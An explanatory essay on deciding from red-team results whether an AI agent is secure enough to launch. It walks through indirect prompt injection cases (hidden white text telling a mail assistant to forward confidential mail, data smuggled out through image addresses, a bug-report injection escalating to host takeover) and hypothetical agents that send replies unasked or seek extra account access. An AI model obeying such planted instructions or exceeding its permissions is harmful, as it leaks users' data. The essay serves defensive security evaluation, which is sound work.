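# Judging from adversarial tests whether an AI agent is ready for production traffic

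## What an AI agent exposes to attackers, and what the release decision asks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and permissions so that it can act as well as answer. For example, it can read meeting invitations, pick a time and send the replies, rather than just suggest a time as a chatbot would. Before a company opens an agent to real users, someone has to decide whether it is secure enough, and much of the evidence for that decision comes from tests in which people attack the agent.

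Teams often have to decide on a release before they have resolved every weakness that testing found. Suppose a team has built a working mail assistant that summarises long threads, drafts replies and sends them. Testers have spent some weeks trying to turn it against its own users, and some of their attacks succeeded. The engineers have fixed several of the weaknesses behind those attacks and are still arguing about the rest. The launch is a week away. Whoever signs off has to judge, from the successful attacks and the repairs made so far, what will happen once strangers can write to the assistant.

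Many organisations seem to be planning to deploy AI agents before they are ready to secure them. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) gives figures from Cisco in which most organisations planned to deploy agents but 29% said they were prepared to secure them. Cisco sells security products, so the exact number deserves little weight.

### The parts of an agent

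*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries (CISA, 2026), describes an agent as a language model together with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. For a release decision, it helps to include the developer's instructions, the permissions and the safeguards as well.

In the mail assistant, the model only takes in text and produces text. The instructions, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls a system prompt, describe the job in ordinary language, and the developer places them ahead of the model's other input. Tools are functions that ordinary software runs when the model's output calls for them, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. Permissions determine which accounts and data those tools can reach. Memory carries notes from one session to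 the next. A safeguard is a protection around the model, such as a filter on incoming mail or a block on sending to unknown addresses.

These work together in a loop. As NIST describes it, the software prompts the model, uses the output to select and call a function, puts the result into the next prompt, and repeats. The loop makes the agent useful, but it also means that when a tool fetches an email, the email's text becomes part of the input from which the model produces its next action.

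An article on Mondaq, by people who test agents for clients, divides the danger along the same lines: the model chooses an action, the tools carry it out, and the agent's access determines how much damage the action can do. The article adds that an agent can often do more than its makers intended. A feature added for convenience, such as inspecting files or installing a helper program, can become a general way to run commands. The team's description of the agent is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could make it do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests judging the danger by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

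The strength of a protection also depends on where it is enforced. An instruction in the system prompt, such as "never forward mail outside the company", is part of the text the model processes, and a clever email may override it. A mail server rule that blocks outside recipients works regardless of what the model produces. Mondaq describes products whose safety controls are written instructions, sometimes in a file the agent can edit.

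All of this is first tested for real in production traffic, where real requests and outside content, some of it hostile, reach an agent that can cause real effects. Before launch, the team writes or chooses most of the mail its assistant reads, but afterwards anyone with a user's address can write to it. An agent that browses the web is even more exposed. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* counts every page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible way in.

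Some of that content is already hostile. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, which comes from a security vendor, cites an April 2026 Google study that searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for instructions aimed at AI systems. Google found pranks, attempts to manipulate search rankings and attempts to steal data, and reported a 32% rise in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. The article acknowledges that the best-known cases are still researchers' demonstrations. The mail team can't tell from either fact how much hostile text will reach its own users' inboxes, so it has good reason not to base the decision on a guess that attackers will stay away.

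### Prompt injection

The attack most relevant to agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts an instruction into the text the model receives. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the agent's interface. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in content that the agent will read while working for someone else.

Anthropic gives an example that fits the mail assistant. A user asks the agent to read the recent mail and draft replies to any meeting requests. One message looks like an enquiry from a vendor but contains white text that the user cannot see. The hidden text instructs the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. The software fetches the message and passes it to the model with the developer's instructions and the user's request.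 If the attack works, the model next outputs a search for "confidential", a series of calls to the send function, and then the drafts, which are all the user sees.

No conventional software failed here. The mail server delivered a valid message, and the send function sent mail from an account that had permission to send it. The attacker didn't need a password and didn't need to see the conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker only needs to be able to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, a document or a database record. The team therefore has to consider attackers who aren't users. Checking users' identities and banning abusive accounts may discourage direct injection, but these measures don't stop a stranger who sends one email, in which case the user is usually the victim.

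Sources classify prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection", uses the term only for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user talks a model into producing something its maker has forbidden. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injection together as direct prompting attacks. The distinction matters in practice because, Willison observes, developers who think prompt injection means coaxing a napalm recipe out of a chatbot tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor and ignore it in their own product.

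A model can act on instructions in a stranger's email, a weakness that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces to the way applications are built. They combine developer instructions and third-party data into a single stretch of natural language, with no reliable way to keep the two separate. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the same failure in terms of authority. Whoever writes a web page may decide what it contains, but may not redefine the task of a user whose agent reads it. The model receives the text with no dependable indication of who was entitled to give it instructions.

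Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Willison named prompt injection after it, and NIST also draws the comparison. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper cure. Developers can use parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never run it. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Techniques that train it to favour instructions, or that label some passages as data, add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

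David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but David C argues that this one cannot. The argument is about current models and might not hold for a different design. A web developer can show that a form no longer permits SQL injection, but the mail team has no equivalent way to show that its assistant is safe. The team will have to decide whether to release the assistant knowing that an attacker could still take it over with an email worded in a way nobody has tried.

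### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

How much harm a takeover can cause depends on what else the agent can do. Willison calls one combination of abilities the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out. The mail assistant has all three abilities by design. Access to a mailbox alone provides the first two, since a mailbox contains private correspondence and anyone can send text to it.

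Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses an almost identical assistant to show that removing any one ability prevents the theft. If the assistant processes mail only from trusted senders, the hidden instruction never reaches the model unless someone has taken over a trusted sender's account. If it runs in a test environment, the instruction reaches the model, but there is no real mail to steal. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it is sent, the assistant may follow the instruction, but the stolen mail does not reach the attacker. The paper concludes that an agent should have at most two of the three abilities within one session, and that an agent that needs all three should not run without supervision.

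The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request provides it, including one that only loads an image or shows the user a link. An attacker can get the agent to write stolen text into an image's address, and the request for that image then delivers the text to the attacker's server. A team that removes the send function but leaves image loading on still leaves a way for data to get out.

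Meta also widens the third ability from communicating to changing anything, which includes bookings, payments and code changes. That seems right, because theft is only one kind of harm. NIST divides the aims of indirect injection into breaching privacy, violating integrity and attacking availability. An agent that gives the user a false summary is an example of an integrity violation. In an availability attack, a hidden instruction might give the agent a long, pointless task or tell it that it may not use its search tool. An injected email could also instruct the assistant to forward that email to everyone in the contact list. The team has to write down which of these outcomes it forbids before anyone can say whether an attack succeeded.

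Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or the milder results of injection, such as misinformation in a reply, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. SC Media also points to a commercial difficulty, arguing that the agents people want are the ones that read their data, take in outside material and act on both. For such an agent, the combination shows where a successful injection would do the most harm, but testing is needed to estimate how likely an injection is to succeed.

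### Attacks, vulnerabilities and findings

The testers' list for the mail assistant records attacks, which are events where someone sent a particular message and the assistant did something forbidden. A vulnerability is the weakness that made an attack possible. White text in an email and a polite request in an attached document may exploit the same vulnerability, in which case blocking white text would not fix it.

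NIST's glossary collects more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*. Most describe a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Several include weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, so an approval screen that users click through without reading would qualify. One definition covers only known weaknesses, so an agent would have no vulnerabilities before its first test. The broader sense is more useful here because a release decision has to allow for weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

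A finding is the written record of one vulnerability: how to reproduce it, how often the attack worked (its attack success rate), what harm it led to, and whether it is open or closed. A finding is closed when tests of the fix, including new attacks on it, support the claim that attackers can no longer exploit the vulnerability. An engineer's note that the fix has shipped does not close a finding.

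A red team usually produces the findings. NIST's glossary entry for *red team* describes a group authorized to imitate an adversary, with the objective of improving security by demonstrating what successful attacks can do and what works for the defenders. The entry does not mention measurement. A red team that gets into the mailbox on the second day has met its objective, and may spend the rest of its time exploiting the same weakness further. Its report will naturally focus on what worked. Judging the assistant also requires a record of the attempts that failed and of how hard the testers tried. The adversarial evidence includes both the successes and the failures.

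Some risk will remain at launch, whatever the team repairs. The glossary defines this *residual risk* as the portion that remains after security measures have been applied. For an agent, it comes from findings that are still open and vulnerabilities nobody has found. David C expects prompt injection to always be part of it, and concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

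### Three questions behind one signature

"Is it secure enough?" bundles together several things that the person signing needs to know separately.

The open findings show what is known to be broken, provided that someone has sorted the attacks into distinct vulnerabilities and tested the repairs. For the mail assistant, they might show that a hidden instruction can still make it forward mail to addresses already in the user's contacts. This fault and its consequence are specific enough that people can debate whether to launch with the fault unfixed.

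No list can show what may be broken that nobody has found, so the team has to infer what it can from the attacks that failed. That inference depends on who attacked, what they knew, how long they tried, and which parts of the agent they left alone. If nobody tried planting text in the assistant's memory, for example, the absence of findings about memory is no evidence that the memory is secure.

The release decision also depends on how well the evidence supports either answer. Suppose two mail assistants each have no open findings. Testers spent an afternoon on the first, pasting in attacks copied from the web, and a month on the second, rewriting their attacks each time one failed. The two reports could carry the same summary line, but only the second would give much reason to believe it. Confidence in a result is separate from the level of security. A single attack that anyone can reproduce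 is strong evidence that an assistant is insecure, but an afternoon of testing that finds nothing is only weak evidence that it is secure.

The answers may support a limited release rather than a plain yes or no. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, keep them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges. The mail team could launch an assistant that drafts replies and lets users send them. That version would need a separate check of images and links, because it would still read strangers' mail alongside private mail.

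## Why checking intended behaviour does not show that an agent is secure

By launch week the mail team has a second set of results, which look much better than the red team's. They come from a functional review, in which the engineers have spent months checking whether the assistant summarises threads correctly, proposes times when the user is free, and drafts replies that people would send. The assistant completes 99% of these tasks. Someone at the launch meeting will probably ask why a few strange emails should hold up a product that works.

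The 99% carries almost no information about security, even if it is accurate, because the functional reviewers and the red team choose tests and count results differently.

### Two reviews of one assistant

The functional reviewers start from a description of the job. They list what users are likely to ask for, write test tasks in roughly the proportions they expect, and fill a test mailbox with ordinary mail. The red team starts from the forbidden outcomes, such as confidential mail reaching an outside address, and works backwards to any input that might cause one, even if it looks like nothing a user would write.

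A functional tester rightly fixes the tasks in advance, because changing them after seeing the results would spoil the estimate. An attacker adapts after each failure and needs only one success, even if it follows forty failures. If instructions hidden in white text in an email fail, the attacker tries an attached document, then a fake message from the IT department, and keeps whatever comes closest to working.

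A pass also means something different in the two reviews. The assistant passes a functional test if what the user asked for happened, and a security test if the forbidden thing did not happen. Checking the latter requires looking at effects nobody requested. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives an example from ordinary software. In 2018, Google introduced an image-cropping tool called Markup with Android 9. The pictures looked cropped, so the tool would have passed a check of its intended behaviour. In 2023, researchers found that it only marked part of the image as cropped and left the data in the file. A user who cropped the number off a photo of a credit card could have shared the number along with the photo.

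A single failure also means something different when someone is attacking the agent. Engineers may reasonably accept an assistant that gets one meeting time wrong in a thousand tasks, because they can expect that sort of mistake about that often. But if one email in a thousand makes it forward the mailbox, they have learned that a working attack exists, and an attacker who finds that email can send only that one.

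### An average and a worst case

The two results can differ greatly. Suppose, for example, that the assistant has 10,000 users who each give it 20 tasks a day. If it completes 99% of them, about 2,000 tasks a day go wrong. Most of these are small errors of different kinds, and users catch many of them before sending a draft.

Suppose an email assistant with 10,000 users drafts replies correctly 99% of the time, but one hidden instruction makes it forward confidential mail 30% of the time. An attacker sends every user a message containing that instruction in one morning. If each user's assistant reads the message once, about 3,000 people have their confidential mail forwarded to the same address. The assistant may still draft the replies it was supposed to draft, so its success rate can stay at 99% throughout the attack.

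The functional review would be unlikely to notice this beforehand. Suppose it covers 1,000 tasks, in which the assistant reads 5,000 messages copied from real inboxes, and one real message in 100,000 contains such an instruction. The chance that the sample includes any is about 5%, and the chance that the reviewers see one succeed is about 1.5%. A larger sample would raise both chances but would not solve the problem, because the attacker decides how common the message is and can go from sending none to reaching every inbox within a day.

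Repeated attempts increase the risk to any particular target. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 83% after five emails and 97% after ten. Independence is a strong assumption, though. The instruction might always work on three users in ten and never on the rest. Sending it again would then gain the attacker nothing, although the mass mailing would still work on the same 3,000 people.

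*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect that attacks on an agent succeed more often when the user's request leaves more open. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do all the tasks on my list". The figures were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. A test suite full of specific requests would therefore make an agent look safer than it is with real users, who tend to delegate the details.

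Results from real attacks also show that a low average success rate can hide a bad worst case. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a month-long public competition in which people attacked 50 everyday agents, including shopping, email and HR assistants. More than 2 million attempts produced about 60,000 policy violations. The great majority of attempts failed, but attackers still broke every agent. The models date from early 2025, and the organisers run such competitions for a living, but the gap between the typical attempt and the best one doesn't depend on the exact figures.

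Adding some attacks to the functional test suite is worth doing, provided that nobody averages their results with the rest. If 50 of the 1,000 tasks contain the hidden instruction, the attack succeeds in 15 of them, and the reviewers mark those 15 as failures, the overall score drops from 99% to about 97.5%. Someone who sees only that score would conclude that the assistant is slightly less reliable, and would not learn that a stranger can take it over.

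### What one success proves

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A program accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. This is often tolerable for ordinary software because most users stay close to the inputs that the testers tried, but attackers look for inputs that the testers missed.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that nobody can observe that a system is secure, because being secure includes avoiding certain outcomes in the future. A break-in, however, is observable once someone recognises it, so one successful attack shows that a system is insecure. A run of failed attacks is consistent with both a secure system and one with a vulnerability that nobody has found.

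The claim that a defence is sufficient can be falsified, since a single email can refute "this assistant resists hidden instructions". No observation can refute pessimistic claims such as "somebody will eventually hijack this assistant" or "no mail assistant is secure without an approval screen". Years without an incident don't refute them, because the incident might come next year. Herley mentions having used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't disprove the rule that such passwords are insecure. As a result, new attacks can always justify adding another safeguard, but nothing can justify removing one. Red teams should keep this in mind when they recommend safeguards.

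Failed attacks still have some value. Herley's argument applies to open-ended claims, and a team can make a narrower one. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot point out that a single counterexample refutes a claim that an event will never happen under stated assumptions. They would give the most trust to claims that have survived determined attempts to refute them.

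The mail team could claim, for example, that an outsider who can email a user but can't see the assistant's output will not, within 500 messages, get the assistant to write to an address outside the user's contacts. This claim specifies the attacker, the effort and the outcome. A single working message would refute it. If a skilled tester fails 500 times, that supports the claim but doesn't prove it, since another tester would have written different messages. The failures can also be used to estimate the risk, given assumptions about how the tester chose the messages. The claim also depends on a precise description of the attacker. Herley gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition so elastic that nobody can ever show it has been met. A claim about a weak attacker, however well it survives testing, is of little use if the assistant will face strong ones.

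Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, regard falsification as outdated philosophy of science and object to the idea that refuting evidence is always definitive. For instance, what counts as authorised is a policy decision. If an email persuades the assistant to send a flight itinerary to the user's husband, whether that is a successful attack depends on what the team forbade beforehand. Spring and colleagues would rather ask whether a generalisation has good evidence behind it, including evidence about mechanisms.

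I think that last point is useful to the mail team.

It suggests asking why an attack failed. If the hidden instruction failed because the mail server refuses outside recipients, it would fail however it was worded. If the model just happened to ignore it, a different wording might succeed. Neither view makes the 99% evidence of security, since an argument based on mechanisms would still need evidence about hostile input.

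Mathematical proof has a similar limit. Böhme gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code to show that it kept information confidential. Four years later, the Spectre attack violated that guarantee by exploiting small differences in timing, which the proof did not cover. Herley and van Oorschot still see value in proofs, because a proof leaves only a short list of assumptions to doubt.

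### Two years of working use at McKinsey

The mail team may also have run a pilot for two months without an incident. McKinsey, the consulting firm, had a much longer record with Lilli, the AI platform it launched in 2023 for searching and analysing its own research. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, over 70% of the firm used Lilli, sending more than 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, used its own AI agent to attack Lilli, without giving the agent a login.

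The attacking agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where software can send requests. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those wrote users' search queries to a database. Lilli's developers had protected the search text against SQL injection with parameterised queries, but they had inserted the field names from each request directly into the database command. The agent altered the field names and read the resulting error messages, and after fifteen rounds it was receiving live data. CodeWall reports that the agent had full read and write access within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a trade publication, that the attack cost $20 in model usage.

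The potential damage is less certain. CodeWall reports that 46.5 million chat messages were within reach and that an attacker could also have rewritten the system prompts that control Lilli's answers. But CodeWall had a product to sell, and its figure counts messages an intruder could have reached, not messages taken. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that the vulnerability existed and was fixed within hours. It adds that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The argument here depends only on the flaw having existed, which both sides accept.

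At the reported rate, Lilli handled about 6 million prompts a year. Those prompts were evidence that it was useful, but they barely tested the flaw. People type search terms and the application normally supplies the field names, so more use of the same kind would not have helped expose the flaw.

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used scanner missed it when CodeWall tried it. Price benefits if other methods look weak, but if the account is right, Lilli had passed adversarial tests as well as functional ones. The flaw also had nothing to do with the language model. A red team that only wrote prompts would probably have missed it too, so the mail team needs someone to attack the ordinary software around its assistant. Böhme recommends responding to such a discovery by repairing both the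 system and the method that failed to find the flaw.

### Three scores for one agent

Researchers can measure usefulness and resistance to attack in the same set-up. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated environments where an agent uses tools on invented data: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. Each environment has user tasks, such as counting the appointments on a certain day, and injection tasks, such as sending the user's Facebook security code to an attacker. The software plants the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read while doing the user's task. Pairing user tasks with injection tasks gave 629 cases in the first version, and *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 in version 1.2.1.

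After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's output and what changed in the mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three measures:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of paired cases in which the agent completes the user's task without adversarial side effects.
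- *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of paired cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The mail team's 99% is its benign utility. The other two measures can't be worked out from that figure, as four imaginary assistants show. As in *SecOPD*, the middle column counts only whether the user's task got done and ignores side effects.

| Imaginary assistant | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Attacker success |
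|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops whenever a message looks suspicious | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Too weak to follow long instructions | 40% | 35% | 4% |
| Obeys the attacker, then finishes the user's task | 95% | 90% | 60% |

The assistant that refuses everything scores as well as any other if attacker success is the only measure. The one that stops at suspicious messages also scores very well, but the middle column shows that anyone with the user's address can put it out of action. Real defences can also make an agent less useful. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a filter that screens what the agent's tools return, and found that it reduced the success rate of a standard fixed attack to 0.0% on every model. It also cut the completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless text that the agent needed. When another model rewrote the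 attack over six rounds, the attack succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini despite the filter.

Weak agents can look secure because they fail at the attacker's task just as they fail at users' tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested this as a reason. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes one check, which is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task then, its failure to do it for an attacker is little evidence that it is secure.

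An agent can also appear secure because it is cautious. In tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but it often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. The researchers switched to a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act. If a team later gives its agent a similar prompt so that it asks users fewer questions, an earlier attack success rate of zero may no longer apply.

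A functional review is most likely to approve the assistant in the last row. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) presents an attack designed to produce this behaviour. The agent carries out the injected task and then finishes the user's, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, the attack succeeded about as often as an earlier one while preserving 11.4 percentage points more of the agent's ordinary usefulness.

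The scores depend on the code that checks the agent's work. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that one AgentDojo check required the target user's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that did the job failed if an attack also caused a second message. Looser checks raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from about 61% to 72%. Some of that gap may come from defining utility differently, since Debenedetti and colleagues had wanted to exclude cases with adversarial side effects. Anyone comparing two agents on this measure needs to know which version of the checks produced each score.

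### What the functional review catches

A red team has little reason to notice that the assistant confuses two colleagues called Anna or books calls in the wrong time zone. Such mistakes can still do serious damage. If the assistant sends a salary spreadsheet to the wrong Anna, it has leaked the spreadsheet without any attacker. Reviewers can also use the functional review to estimate how often such mistakes happen in normal use, which they can't do from a list of successful attacks.

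Tests of intended behaviour also show whether security measures block legitimate requests. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes how the consultancy built a fictional travel assistant and had a security company attack it. The security company's firewall blocked 94% of attacks at the user's input, but also 4% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a firewall would wrongly block 8,000 of the mail team's 200,000 daily tasks. The team should therefore rerun its ordinary tasks whenever it adds a safeguard.

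Some failures don't require hostile intent. The red team at Milliman found that a request for everything about every hotel in Cornwall triggered so many tool calls that an outside service reached its usage limit. The testers classed this as denial of service, but a tourist could have typed the same request. Functional reviewers could find this kind of problem by including broad and badly worded requests in their tests.

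They are also well suited to catching an agent that exceeds its instructions when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to draft replies to three meeting requests, and it drafts them, sends them, and declines a fourth meeting that clashed. A reviewer who reads only the drafts will mark the task as complete. To catch the rest, the reviewer has to compare the mailbox and calendar before and after, and treat every change the user didn't ask for as a failure. The strict inbox count that caused trouble in AgentDojo under attack is a sensible check here, because without an attacker, any extra message must come from the agent.

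The reviewers can also include tasks that the assistant cannot finish within its permissions, such as booking a room in a calendar it may only read. The assistant should report that it couldn't make the booking. If it looks for another account that can edit the calendar, the team has a problem to fix before launch. That behaviour is also a good starting point for the red team, since an attacker may only need to trigger something the assistant already does unasked.

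## Turning successful attacks into a list of distinct vulnerabilities

A red team with automated tools can produce thousands of successful attacks. Engineers repair the weaknesses that these attacks exploited, so before anyone can decide on a release, someone has to work out how many distinct weaknesses there are and how much harm each could do.

Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads emailed tickets, opens attachments, looks up customers and orders, and replies without a person checking. A tester emails it a question about a delivery, with a document attached. The agent answers the question but also gives the home address of another customer, a fictional one created for the test. The shop now knows that the attack succeeded, but very little else about it.

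### From a success to a finding

The tester first tries to reproduce the leak by resending the ticket in a fresh session, with the agent's memory cleared and the test data restored. They check the tool calls and the outgoing email, since an agent's own account of what it did can be wrong. They also send the ticket without the hostile passage. If the address still appears, the agent is leaking data with no attacker involved, which is a different problem.

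A few failed repeats don't show that a successful attack was a fluke. If an attack works 10% of the time, ten repeats will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The tester needs a few dozen runs, which also give a first estimate of the attack success rate. If the shop's attack works in 18 of 60 runs, for example, the estimate is 30%.

To find the cause, the tester changes one thing at a time and reruns the attack. Moving the passage from the attachment to the body of the email makes little difference, so the software that opens attachments is probably not at fault. The tester then restricts the lookup tool to the customer who sent the ticket. The model still requests the other customer's record in 17 of 60 runs, but the tool blocks every request and nothing leaks. So the attack depended on two weaknesses: the model follows instructions in a ticket, and the lookup tool, when unrestricted,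 will fetch any customer's record for any ticket.

A tester often does much less harm than an attacker could. This tester got one address, but the lookup tool's account can read the records of all 80,000 customers, and nothing limits the number of lookups per ticket. The finding should therefore give the loss of the whole customer list as the worst outcome, preferably after a follow-up test on invented data.

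*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case where the worst outcome was much more serious than the first symptom. In 2025 their team at IBM Research tested a commercial agent that diagnosed bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone who could open a bug report could include invisible instructions in it. The mildest result was a misleading suggested fix. But the agent also had a tool for running a limited set of commands, and the tool's filter didn't block some ways for permitted commands to start others. The testers used this flaw to take control of the environment hosting the agent, from which they could connect to an outside server and reach stored copies of other repositories. Having the source code sped up their work, but they think a determined outsider could have succeeded without it.

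The record should also include the exact configuration, because a new model version, a reworded system prompt or a different permission could each change the result. The shop's complete record might look like this. Its severity row uses two scoring systems explained later.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | F-14: the agent can send one customer's data to another person |
| Attacker | Anyone who can email the support address; needs no account or password |
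| How to reproduce | Email an ordinary delivery question with a document attached. The document contains a passage that poses as a note from shop staff and asks for a different customer's details. A restricted folder holds the exact file. |
| Success rate | 18 of 60 runs, each in a fresh session; 0 of 60 without the passage |
| Observed outcome | The reply contained one invented customer's name and home address |
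| Worst outcome | Loss of names, addresses and order histories for all 80,000 customers. In a follow-up test, one reply contained 25 invented records. Refunds are out of reach because the payment system requires staff approval. |
| Cause | The lookup tool uses an account that can read every customer's record, whoever sent the ticket |
| Type of fault | Permissions |
| Related finding | F-09: the model follows instructions in ticket text (model behaviour) |
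| Attacks merged | 212 of the 240 successes in the log, using two techniques |
| Configuration | Model X, version of 4 November 2026, temperature 0.7; system prompt revision 31; lookup tool 2.4 with its standard service account; incoming-mail filter on; memory empty; tested 12 November 2026 |
| Severity | CVSS 4.0 base score 8.7 (High); AIVSS 0.8 score 9.3 (Critical) |
| Status | Open |

### Thousands of successes, few techniques

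Most of the entries in the shop's log turned out to be the same finding. Automated tools tend to produce this repetition because developers usually train or tune them to succeed, and the easiest way to succeed again is to reword an attack that just worked. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a method can get a high raw count by finding many variants of one jailbreak. They therefore required their search to cover several categories of threat and avoid near-copies.

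*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, tested whether a larger set of successful attacks is more valuable. It used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when the target agent obeys. The researchers ran both tools on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer produced 4,282 working attacks and PISmith produced 7,132. PISmith also succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer.

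They then trained two target models to resist each collection, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning, and attacked the trained models in three ways not used in training. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attack, while supervised fine-tuning teaches it to copy what it did when there was no attack. The table shows how many of 40 tasks were hijacked by whichever of the three attacks did best.

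| Model and training method | Attacks collected: RL-Hammer / PISmith | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 / 7,132 | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 4,282 / 7,132 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 / 1,783 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,671 / 1,783 | 6 | 8 |

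In three of the four set-ups, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, but I wouldn't put much weight on that. The two Llama results differ by only one and two tasks, and the Llama collections were almost the same size. Where the sizes differed a lot, the results point in opposite directions, and only the gap of 19 against 11 is large. If the 19 and 11 are treated as independent samples, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two collections were equally good. The researchers also deliberately chose 40 tasks that were difficult to defend, where simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the figures don't estimate how often these agents would be hijacked in general.

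The study shows that collecting 2,850 more working attacks does not necessarily produce a safer agent. He and colleagues think this is at least partly because the tools kept reusing a few techniques, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

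To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then condensed the descriptions into a set of recurring techniques. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques accounted for a separate family of attacks. The grade levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen3-4B and stagnated or drifted down after an early point for PISmith's, which suggests that later attacks added little that was new.

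That fits the explanation, although nobody has checked the grading model against human judgements, and the researchers don't claim that low variety is the only cause. It is also easier to see how repetition would make extra attacks useless than how it would make them harmful.

PIPETTE, the tool the researchers built in response, provides better evidence. It gives its attacker an extra reward when a working attack uses a technique that the collection doesn't already explain. It gathered 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other two tools, and training on its collections gave the best result in all four set-ups, with 1 to 8 of 40 tasks hijacked. A large collection is evidently fine if it is varied, though the three tools also differed in how they sampled attacks.

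A figure like "7,132 successful attacks" in a red team's report mostly reflects how long the tool ran and how it was rewarded. The number of techniques is more informative, but it depends on who sorts the attacks. *AutoPI* (2026), which reports the variety of techniques alongside the success rate, notes that existing lists of techniques, including NIST's, have overlapping categories. Two analysts could therefore classify the same attack differently and arrive at different totals.

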